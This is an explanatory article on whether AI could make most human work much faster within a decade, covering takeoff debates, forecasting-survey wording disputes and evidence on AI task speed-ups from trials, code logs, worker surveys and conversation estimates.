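# Rapid AI transitions: how AI could speed up most human work within a decade, how likely that is, and how to plan for it

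## What a rapid AI transition would be, and where AI stood in late 2026

A rapid AI transition is a period of ten years or less in which artificial intelligence makes most human work much quicker. Quicker means that a task, such as preparing a tax return, providing a day of hospital care or rewiring a kitchen, takes fewer hours of human labour. The definition covers the whole economy, so a decade in which programmers and translators worked ten times as fast while builders, cooks and carers went on as before would not qualify. Economists, forecasters and AI companies disagree about whether such a period is coming. Governments, firms and workers would prepare for it quite differently than for a slow spread of better software.

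Three jobs, with invented hours, show what would have to change. A bookkeeper for several small shops spends 30 hours a week matching receipts to bank statements and preparing returns, and ten talking to the owners and tracking down missing receipts. If AI cuts the 30 hours to three, the week's work takes 13 hours, about a third as long as before. A hospital nurse might spend ten hours of a 36-hour week on notes and handover summaries, which AI might cut to two. Washing patients, placing drips and sitting with frightened families take as long as before, so the same work takes 28 hours, and the nurse is less than a third faster. An electrician who spends six hours of a 40-hour week on quotes, permits and invoices gains even less, because 34 hours of work such as pulling cable would remain even if software did all the paperwork instantly.

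Faster paperwork alone therefore cannot make most work much quicker. Speeding up work on the ward and the building site would probably take capable robots, or a way of organising the work that needs fewer hands-on hours. The definition does not depend on what happens to the hours saved. The bookkeeper might take on three times as many shops, finish the week's work by Tuesday afternoon or lose the job.

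### From capable AI to higher output

Several steps lie between a capable AI and a richer economy, and each can happen without the next. AI is capable of the task once a system exists that could match the receipts correctly. The task gets quicker when the bookkeeper uses that system and spends less time on the receipts, even after checking its work. The whole job gets quicker only if such tasks fill enough of the week. Then other firms have to buy the system, trust it and reorganize their offices around it. Output rises if the hours saved go into producing something people want to buy.

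Economic studies of AI tend to say little about that last condition. Nearly all of them are about how much AI could raise productivity, and few address what the extra productivity will be for. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) makes this complaint at length. It argues that growth comes from meeting people's needs and wants, so producing things faster adds little if nobody lacks them.

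Two feedback loops could speed up the whole sequence. In the first, AI systems that write code and run experiments help researchers find better training methods, and those methods produce systems that help even more. In the second, AI revenue pays for more computing, which makes AI more capable, and more capable AI brings in more revenue.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models both loops and uses terms that are common throughout the field. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing it takes to reach a given level of AI capability. By one simple measure, the computing needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half times a year. Effective compute is the computing used to train a model, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company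 that uses four times as much computing as last year, with methods two and a half times as efficient, has ten times the effective compute.

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another, with everything else held constant. Suppose that one percent better algorithms make AI half a percent more capable, and that one percent more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms by 0.8 percent. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8. Elasticities multiply around a loop, so one percent better algorithms speed up the discovery of further improvements by 0.4 percent. Whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power depends on the size of such elasticities.

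In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a research loop in which more capable AI provides more research labour, this labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson's main doubt is about the second step, because extra labour is of little use if every idea has to wait for computing power to test it. Cunningham and colleagues add a different worry, that AI might improve quickly at the narrow skills that AI research needs without getting much better at the rest of the economy's work.

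Three brakes act against the loops.

- **Slow steps** are necessary parts of a job or production process that AI does not speed up, like the nurse's hands-on care. Economists call them weak links or bottlenecks, and they take up a growing share of the time as everything around them gets quicker.
- **Slow adoption** can hold back even a system that does the work as well and as cheaply as people do, because habits, contracts and regulation change at their own pace.
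- **Physical inputs** such as land, energy, machines and chips take time to build or buy. A faster design office does not make concrete set sooner.

### Two yardsticks for AI progress

Single benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) can't measure AI progress for long, because the best models reach the top of a typical one within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score. Epoch estimates which benchmarks are harder by comparing the results of models that have taken several of them, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on the hard ones. ECI points have no natural unit. For a sense of scale, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, two small OpenAI models from August 2025, scored about 139 and 142 respectively, and solved 8 and 19 percent of FrontierMath, a set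 of very hard mathematics problems.

The other common measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in 2025. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, METR pays skilled people to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the AI on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. For GPT-5, that length was about two hours and 17 minutes.

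The figure measures how long tasks take a person, though people often misread it as how long an AI can run by itself. An AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do anyone's full day of work. METR's human testers start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire, so they take longer than someone who already knows it. The tasks also come with complete instructions and results that a program can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

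Time horizons may be much shorter on real tasks than on tidy ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from models' ECI scores with AI companies' own data on how their staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Time horizons are therefore good evidence of the direction and speed of progress, but much weaker evidence of how much of a given job AI can do.

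### Origins of the idea

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic description of the research loop in 1965. He reasoned that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for the same process.

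A debate about speed followed, known as the AI takeoff debate. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky argued that a single project might pull far ahead of the rest of the world in a short time, while Hanson expected gains to build up across many firms. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff in measurable terms, as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19 percent a year over those four years, far faster than any on record for the world as a whole.

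Economists approached the subject through models of economic growth, which already offered a reason why Good's "unquestionably" might be too strong. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has taken more and more research effort because new ideas become harder to find. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions under which automation by AI could still make growth accelerate, or even explode.

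An economy can reinvest its output in machines, power stations and computers, but it cannot reinvest in people in the same way, because birth rates and migration set their number, as Discover Magazine explains. If AI can replace human labour, that limit no longer applies. Output could then pay for more AI workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. In 2023 Tom Davidson built an early formal model of a takeoff, centred on the supply of computing power.

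The same year, the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated explosive growth in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*. Clancy acknowledged that some countries have grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones, and thought this was a good reason to give explosive growth some chance, but added that hardly anyone attributes that growth to a sudden influx of intelligence.

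### AI in December 2026

The strongest public models can now complete technical tasks that take a human expert about a working week. METR extended its task suite in November to measure this (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is among these models, and that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The models' judgment lags behind, and METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations that the models designed for them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that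 would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. AI also appears to be speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted from the published version. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI.

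### The two camps

Many of the people who build AI, or work closely with them, expect an abrupt change. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", an old word for the point at which technology changes too fast to foresee the result. *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) disputes the remark. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a stronger system in 2027, one so good at research that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This group considers automating research the most important step, because they expect the remaining obstacles to fall much faster after it than past experience suggests.

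Most economists expect a gradual transition, mainly because production needs many different things at once, and making some of them nearly free helps only until the others run short (*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, 2026). They also point to how long firms have taken to reorganise around earlier technologies. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a collection of forecasts in which AI adds anything from 0.1 to 30 percent to annual growth over the next decade. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) presents a model called GATE, which combines investment in computing, AI automation and the wider economy in one set of equations so that economists and AI optimists can both try out their assumptions.

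Discussion has not brought the camps closer together. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. Participants read one another's reasons and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers, but the gap between the groups widened. The institute then had 22 people who disagreed about AI spend 20 to 80 hours each learning to summarise the other side's arguments to its satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either.

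Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), which recounts both attempts from a sceptic's side, blames the failure on weak arguments in both camps, which leave people relying on starting beliefs formed over a lifetime, mostly from evidence unrelated to AI. The article's example is a 2026 growth model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. Growth exceeds 20 percent a year under some assumptions and continues much as before under others, so the model gives neither camp much reason to change its view.

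## Turning the idea into a question with a yes-or-no answer

Some of the disagreement about rapid transitions comes from people answering different questions. An engineer who gives one an 80 percent chance may mean that AI will be able to do most office work by 2036. An economist who says 5 percent may mean that the economy will be growing by 10 percent a year. Both could be right. To compare their forecasts, or to find out later who was closer, they need a single question with a date on it. The working question is:

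> By the end of 2036, will more than half of the work done in the United States in 2025, weighted by paid hours, take at most a third of the human time it took then, at no lower quality?

Someone else could reasonably have worded it differently, and some of the differences would change the answer.

### What the wording settles

The question has to specify the unit in which "most work" is measured. In 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart asked AI researchers when machines would be able to outdo people, sometimes at all tasks and sometimes at all occupations. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks but only by 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is arguably just a bundle of tasks. Bouchard (2025) cites this gap as a warning about wording in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. The working question counts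 finished pieces of work, such as a rewired kitchen, so slow steps reduce the measured speed-up. None of the nurse's hours would count towards the required half, however quick the notes became, while the bookkeeper's week would only just qualify.

Whether work is weighted by wages or by hours matters because office work tends to pay better than manual work. Suppose an economy has 60 hours of manual work at $20 an hour and 40 hours of office work at $60. Office work makes up 40 percent of the hours but two-thirds of the wages. If AI tripled the speed of all the office work and nothing else, the answer would be yes when weighting by wages and no when weighting by hours. Wages are a better guide to how much output might rise, but hours are closer to what people ordinarily mean by "most work". If hours are used, a yes is hard to reach without robots or some other way to speed up manual jobs.

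The question asks for a cut to a third because a good decade of ordinary progress could meet a much lower bar, while requiring a tenfold speed-up would exclude changes big enough to upend most jobs. American output per hour tends to rise by about 2 percent a year, which by itself would cut the human time for a given piece of work by about a fifth between 2025 and 2036. Cutting it to a third over the same 11 years takes growth of about 10.5 percent a year. The bar is also high enough that the question needn't mention AI or measure how much of the saving AI caused, because nothing else in view could produce such a large saving across half the economy.

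The list of work stays fixed at what people did in 2025. If nobody orders a certain kind of report by 2036, the judges estimate how long one would take with the methods in normal use that year. Otherwise an economy could look faster just because it had dropped its slowest services.

Human time differs from calendar time. An AI that prepares a set of accounts overnight saves the bookkeeper a day of work, even if the client gets them no sooner. Faster approval might bring a drug to patients two years earlier without saving its developers an hour of work. Human time includes checking and correcting what the AI produces. It should also include work that firms shift to their customers, since a shop that replaces cashiers with self-checkout leaves customers to do some of the cashiers' work.

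The United States keeps detailed statistics on hours and pay. Many of the leading AI companies are there, so adoption may come early. A worldwide version of the question would be harder to satisfy, while a version that counted any country would be much easier, because one small, rich state could be enough for a yes.

The closing date makes the question narrower than the idea behind it. If most work became much quicker between 2033 and 2042, that would be a rapid transition, but the answer to the working question would probably be no. The chance of a yes is therefore lower than the chance of a rapid transition at some point this century, and may be much lower. A survey can ask separately whether a transition will happen and when. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that did this for artificial general intelligence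 (AGI), asking for the probability that it would exist before 2100 and then, assuming that it would, for the year. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

That survey's answer is decided by a majority of its panellists. Official statistics are more objective where they exist. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in early 2030, as measured in a future edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If the bank doesn't repeat the study, a panel of experts picks a substitute. That question is easy to settle, but an hour spent using a chatbot counts in full whether it saves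 50 minutes or none. No official statistic tracks how long a fixed list of work takes at constant quality, so the working question needs a panel too. A sensible procedure would be for labour economists to draw a random sample of 2025 work, weighted by hours, compare time records from 2025 and 2036, and decide by majority, with a tie counting as no.

### Three thresholds

The working question is about deployment, because it concerns what happens in workplaces. The date of deployment is easy to confuse with two other dates.

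- The **capability threshold** is the date at which existing AI could deliver the speed-up in the working question if everyone used it well.
- The **deployment threshold** is the date at which that speed-up is happening in actual workplaces.
- The **output threshold** is a year in which an advanced economy grows by 10 percent or more.

Deployment can't come before capability, so someone who puts the chance of reaching the capability threshold by 2036 at 30 percent can't put the chance of a yes answer any higher.

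The output threshold has no fixed place in the order. Workers might take the saved hours as leisure, and output would hardly change. Or AI might run new factories that make things nobody made in 2025, and output would soar while nurses and electricians worked much as before. The threshold should also exclude growth that comes from accounting effects or from rebounds after a slump. Ireland's measured output, for example, grew by about 25 percent in 2015, mostly because multinational companies moved assets there.

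### Definitions already in use

Davidson's 2023 model measures a takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was about three years, with a 20 percent chance of more than ten. The estimate depends on how the start and end points are defined. Davidson put the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years at 50 percent under this definition, but at 30 percent when counting only tasks within AI research.

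This measures capability, and it gives a duration but no date. AI could make the full advance in capability between 2040 and 2043, which would be too late for the working question. Even if it did so by 2033, the answer might be no, because Davidson thought that deploying AI in nearly all tasks would probably take about ten years. The measure also covers only cognitive tasks, which leave out much of what nurses and electricians do.

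Christiano's test uses economic output to distinguish slow takeoff from fast, based on whether the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Both kinds of takeoff are far beyond the output threshold, so the test doesn't apply if growth never becomes explosive. Its result could also come in the 2040s, years after the working question had been answered no.

The Forecasting Research Institute's "rapid progress" scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030, not how widely it is used. AI can do at least as well as any paralegal, customer service worker, administrative worker or freelance software engineer. It can write prize-winning novels and do years of research in months or days, and robots can wash dishes and fix plumbing in any home in the world. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's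 pay. A world that matched the whole description would probably have passed the capability threshold, or come close, but firms would still have to buy the robots and reorganise. Even if this scenario came true, the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected growth of only about 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s.

METR and the same institute ran a small pilot survey about a threefold acceleration in AI progress. They asked how likely it was that effective compute would multiply by at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. If it grew tenfold a year over those six years, a millionfold in all, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to match that in two. This question doesn't match any of the three thresholds, because it concerns how fast models improve, not what they can do for a worker such as a nurse. AI companies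 could even achieve part of the growth by buying more chips. METR also saw signs that participants had understood the definition in different ways, despite the effort put into it.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind Lifland and colleagues' forecasts, uses milestones inside AI companies. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an "automated coder" exists once the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. The engineers might still be doing useful work at that point. A "superhuman AI researcher" can do the whole job of an AI researcher better than the best humans. Both milestones measure AI's capability in jobs that few people hold. Software developers are about one in a hundred American workers, and AI researchers are far fewer. Reaching either milestone would matter for the working question because of the research loop,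 but would not settle it.

### A survey question that went wrong

The institute's scenarios first appeared in a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, where they caused trouble. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), drew on 339 experts. One of its 18 questions described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would, at that date, choose each scenario as the best match. The institute then announced the average answers as probabilities, with a 23 percent chance of rapid progress and a 28 percent chance of slow progress.

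Bouchard objected first to the options. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, resolve most customer complaints and make songs as good as a major label's. Robots in that scenario could load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help. Someone who expected AI to stall had no suitable option to choose. Worse, labelling this much progress "slow" might have nudged everyone else towards expecting more.

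Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that "best match" also covers worlds where AI progresses less than in the slow scenario. Murphy added that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and that other questions on the panel covered low outcomes. Some respondents had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued that the answers showed little sign that the wording had nudged respondents, since most did not treat the slow scenario as a high bar. Bouchard answered that if the slow scenario had received a large share, that could equally have been taken as proof that respondents had seen past the wording. Measuring how much the wording mattered would require putting a second version of the question to other respondents.

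Bouchard is right about that, and that the question needed a lower option. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* rates capability and adoption separately and includes a scenario called "Slow Burn", in which progress slows. But in December 2025 Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario by 2030 at well under one in a thousand. Within a year the strongest models could finish technical tasks that take an expert a week, so the forecast was far too pessimistic, at least about software, and the slow scenario may prove easy to reach despite the question's poor design.

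The other flaw, which the pseudonymous writer titotal identified in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, was that the report mixed up three quantities: the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panellists who will choose it. The survey asked for the share, which is like forecasting that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote, not that the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning. A footnote described the answers as the chance that "rapid" would be the most common choice, and the main text presented them as the chance of rapid progress.

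An example adapted from titotal shows how far an expert's answer can be from their belief. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. They think 90 percent of panellists will recognise it if it happens, and 20 percent will choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. The expected share choosing "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent. That is the best answer under the institute's scoring rule, which penalises the square of the error. If the rule penalised the size of the error instead, the best answer would be 20 percent, the share in the likelier case. The belief also can't be inferred from the answer. An expert who says 50 percent may think rapid progress has an even chance of happening, or may expect the panel to vote more or less at random whatever happens.

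Few respondents are likely to have worked all this out while reading a question three and a half pages long. At least one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, admitted to misreading it.

The institute defended the design but had corrected the text by early December 2025. Ezra Karger told titotal that asking about the panel gives researchers something they can score in 2030, even if people still disagree about which scenario came true, and keeps a stubborn expert's own view out of the answer. Karger added that the report's five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence, so the error did not affect them much. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but pointed out that this was one of only a handful of questions about AI progress in general, and the one people were most likely to quote. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panellists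 will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario, which is clumsy but faithful to the survey question.

titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario, and adding separate questions about the panel for scoring. The survey by Karger and colleagues, which began in October 2025, before the dispute, goes part of the way. It asks for the probability that each scenario will be a future panel's most common choice, and reminds respondents to allow for disagreement among the judges. It still offers nothing below slow progress, and it shows respondents the earlier panel's average answers before they give their own, which could pull them towards those numbers.

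The working question has no missing option, because a world in which AI stalls counts as a no. But the panel of judges could still get the answer wrong, so a forecaster should first write down the chance that the speed-up will happen, then adjust for the chance of a wrong ruling.

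## Measuring how much AI speeds up single tasks

A panel judging the working question would need to know how long work takes with and without AI. Most research on this covers single tasks, and most of it concerns software. A task speed-up is the human time a task takes without AI divided by the human time it takes with AI, at equal quality. If a report takes a person four hours without AI and one hour with it, the speed-up is four.

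Studies report speed-ups in different units, which are easy to mix up. An 80 percent cut in the time a task takes is a fivefold speed-up, and a 50 percent cut is a twofold one. Fifty percent more output per hour is a 1.5-fold speed-up. The working question requires a threefold speed-up, or a 67 percent cut in time.

Researchers mainly measure speedups by running randomised trials, counting output in activity logs, asking workers, or having an AI use its own conversations with users to estimate the time saved. The results range from slightly below 1x, meaning a slowdown, to about 17x. Better AI explains some of that range, but much of it comes from the method.

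### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or for which tasks, and compare how long the work takes with and without it. People therefore can't make AI look good by saving it for the tasks it does best. The usual weakness is that a careful trial takes months to run and publish. By then people have moved on to better models, so the result tends to understate how much current AI speeds up work.

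METR's early 2025 trial, once the most quoted evidence on the subject, is now mainly of historical interest. Sixteen experienced developers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse) picked tasks from projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, a speed-up factor of 0.84. The confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent longer.

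METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers needed 18 percent less time with AI (a speed-up factor of 1.22), and the new ones needed 4 percent less (a factor of 1.04). Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

METR thinks the new figures are too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and one described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to developers' reluctance. Developers who did other work while an AI agent was running struggled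 to say how long each task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

Shorter trials with better pay might bring the reluctant developers back. Researchers could also assign fixed tasks, but they would then be measuring the speedup on work they picked rather than work the developers would pick themselves.

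Outside software, much of the trial evidence comes from earlier chatbots. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reviews studies of customer support, law, consulting, writing and coding, and puts most of the gains at 15 to 50 percent. In a 2023 trial by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, for example, professionals with ChatGPT finished short writing tasks in about 40 percent less time, a speed-up of about 1.7. Those tasks were self-contained and needed no knowledge of anyone's clients or colleagues, which probably made the chatbot look more useful than it would be in ordinary work, but it was also far weaker than today's models.

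### Activity logs

Software companies keep records of who changed which code and when. These logs cover thousands of people doing their normal jobs over several years, which no trial can match. But they count output, not time or quality, and people choose when to start using AI. Raw counts therefore usually overstate the gain. Busy people may adopt AI first, and counts may rise because people split their work into smaller pieces or work longer hours.

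*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are packages of code changes that developers submit for approval. Pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

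That doubling includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use had not changed. Their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods, which compared new users only with people who had not yet started, gave about 1.15, and neither result was clearly different from no effect.

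The true figure could be higher or lower than 1.46. It could be higher because better models and automatic code reviewers reached many developers at about the same time, so comparing colleagues misses part of AI's effect. It could be lower because productive people may use AI more, which could explain some of the gap between the heaviest users, who roughly tripled their output, and light users, who gained nothing.

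He and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had gamed the target. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so people weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Quality is harder to judge. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Developers didn't undo changes more often than before, which is reassuring, but that is a crude test of quality. The company paid for as much AI as its staff wanted, so He and colleagues consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

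What the researchers count can matter more than how they count it. Demirer and colleagues combined records from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. Their data covered more than 100,000 developers. They matched those who had taken up AI with similarly active people from the same week a year earlier, when fewer had access to it. For developers who used every generation of tool, up to agents that work unattended, output rose by the following factors:

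| What the researchers counted | Output with AI, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

The 180 percent rise in commits and the 30 percent rise in releases come from the same developers. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work, such as review, between writing code and publishing it. Of the measures in the table, releases are the closest to a finished piece of work, so they best match the working question. But one release can contain much more than another, so 1.3 may be too low. It would be too high if the extra releases were worse. Demirer and colleagues couldn't measure quality directly, but in four app marketplaces they found that total use of new apps hadn't risen, even though developers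 were publishing more of them.

Heavy use of AI doesn't guarantee a large gain in productivity. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, inexperienced programmers used AI for 37 percent of their code and experienced ones for 27 percent, but only the experienced ones became more productive. AI had raised overall productivity by 3.6 percent by the end of 2024, when the tools were much weaker than in 2026.

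### Workers' own reports

Surveys are cheap and can cover a whole job, including work that logs don't record. But people have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI, and they tend to overestimate. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed afterwards that AI had reduced their time by about a fifth, but it had increased it by about that much, an error of around 40 percentage points. The trial had only 16 developers, but METR knows of no other study that has compared workers' beliefs about their time savings with measurements for the same workers.

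Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three different ways how much more value they were producing, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Both results can be right, because a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week may barely improve the research.

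Respondents put their gain in value a year earlier at 1.3 times and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

The answers are probably too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts were presumably more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 error, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Two of them had published work that METR could inspect, and it concluded that both had exaggerated.

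Developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had cut their time by a fifth, which would be a speed-up of 1.25. The real figure was 0.84, so they overstated their speed by about half. If METR's respondents made the same proportional error, their median speed-up would be about two instead of the three they reported. There is no particular reason to expect the error to have stayed the same size, but two is a reasonable rough estimate for someone who needs a single number.

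A larger survey supports the view that gains are common, but it did not measure them. Anthropic (2026) linked the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their activity. Of these users, 86 percent reported gains in speed, 82 percent in the scope of their work and 69 percent in its quality. Anthropic had filtered out infrequent users, and about 30 percent of the sample worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of American workers.

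### Estimates from AI conversations

AI companies can study far more kinds of work than software researchers can, because people use their products for tasks as varied as writing tax letters and planning lessons. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate, from 100,000 conversations, how long each task would have taken a professional alone and how long it had taken with AI. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about an hour and a half without AI, and that AI reduced the time by about 80 percent, a fivefold speed-up. The estimated saving was only 20 percent for checking diagnostic images, which experts already do quickly, but about 95 percent for compiling information from reports.

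Anthropic tested how well Claude could judge the length of 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their hours. Claude ranked the tasks by length only slightly less accurately than the developers' own advance estimates did (a correlation of 0.44, against 0.50), although it saw only a title and a short description of each. This is a decent result, but the test covered only software, and measuring a speedup also requires knowing how long tasks take with AI.

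The bigger error is in the estimate of how long a task takes with AI, because a conversation log doesn't include the hour the user later spends checking figures or rewriting a page. Anthropic acknowledges this and notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, ranging from 56 percent down to a net loss of time.

In January 2026 Anthropic published an update based on conversations from November 2025. For tasks whose prompts took a high-school education to understand, the speed-up was ninefold. For college-level tasks it was twelvefold, but Claude succeeded at only 66 percent of them.

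Those failures greatly reduce the speed-up. Suppose a worker tries AI on every college-level task and does the task by hand whenever AI fails. The attempts take a twelfth of the original time, about 8 percent, and redoing the failures takes another 34 percent. The total is 42 percent, so the speed-up is 2.4. If AI succeeded 90 percent of the time, the speed-up would be about 5.5. Making AI answer twice as fast, with the same failure rate, would raise it only to 2.6. These estimates are a little low in one respect, because a failed attempt often contains something useful. They are too high in another, because they assume the worker notices every failure without spending time checking. When Anthropic adjusted for failures using a different method, its estimate of the gain to American productivity growth fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 1.0 and 1.2.

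Most of those conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. Newer models presumably fail less often, which by this calculation would help more than extra speed.

### Why speed on a chosen task overstates the gain

People bring AI the tasks that they expect it to do well. On METR's fixed set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about half the time when the task would take a person about two hours. Anthropic found that on Claude.ai, its success rate fell to half only for tasks of about 19 hours. Users helped by breaking long jobs into steps and correcting mistakes, but they had also chosen which tasks to bring. Scientists are selective too, though less so. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7 percent of researchers' Claude sessions, but only an estimated 27.6 percent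 of their working time.

AI also changes what people spend their day on. METR (2026) therefore separates the speed-up on old tasks, meaning the ones people would do if AI didn't exist, from the speed-up on new tasks, the ones they choose once it does. Let *t₀* be the time each kind of task takes without AI and *t₁* the time with it, and let *x₀* and *x₁* be how many of each kind people do before and after AI arrives. In METR's notation, slightly simplified:

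> old-task speed-up = Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀
>
> new-task speed-up = Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁

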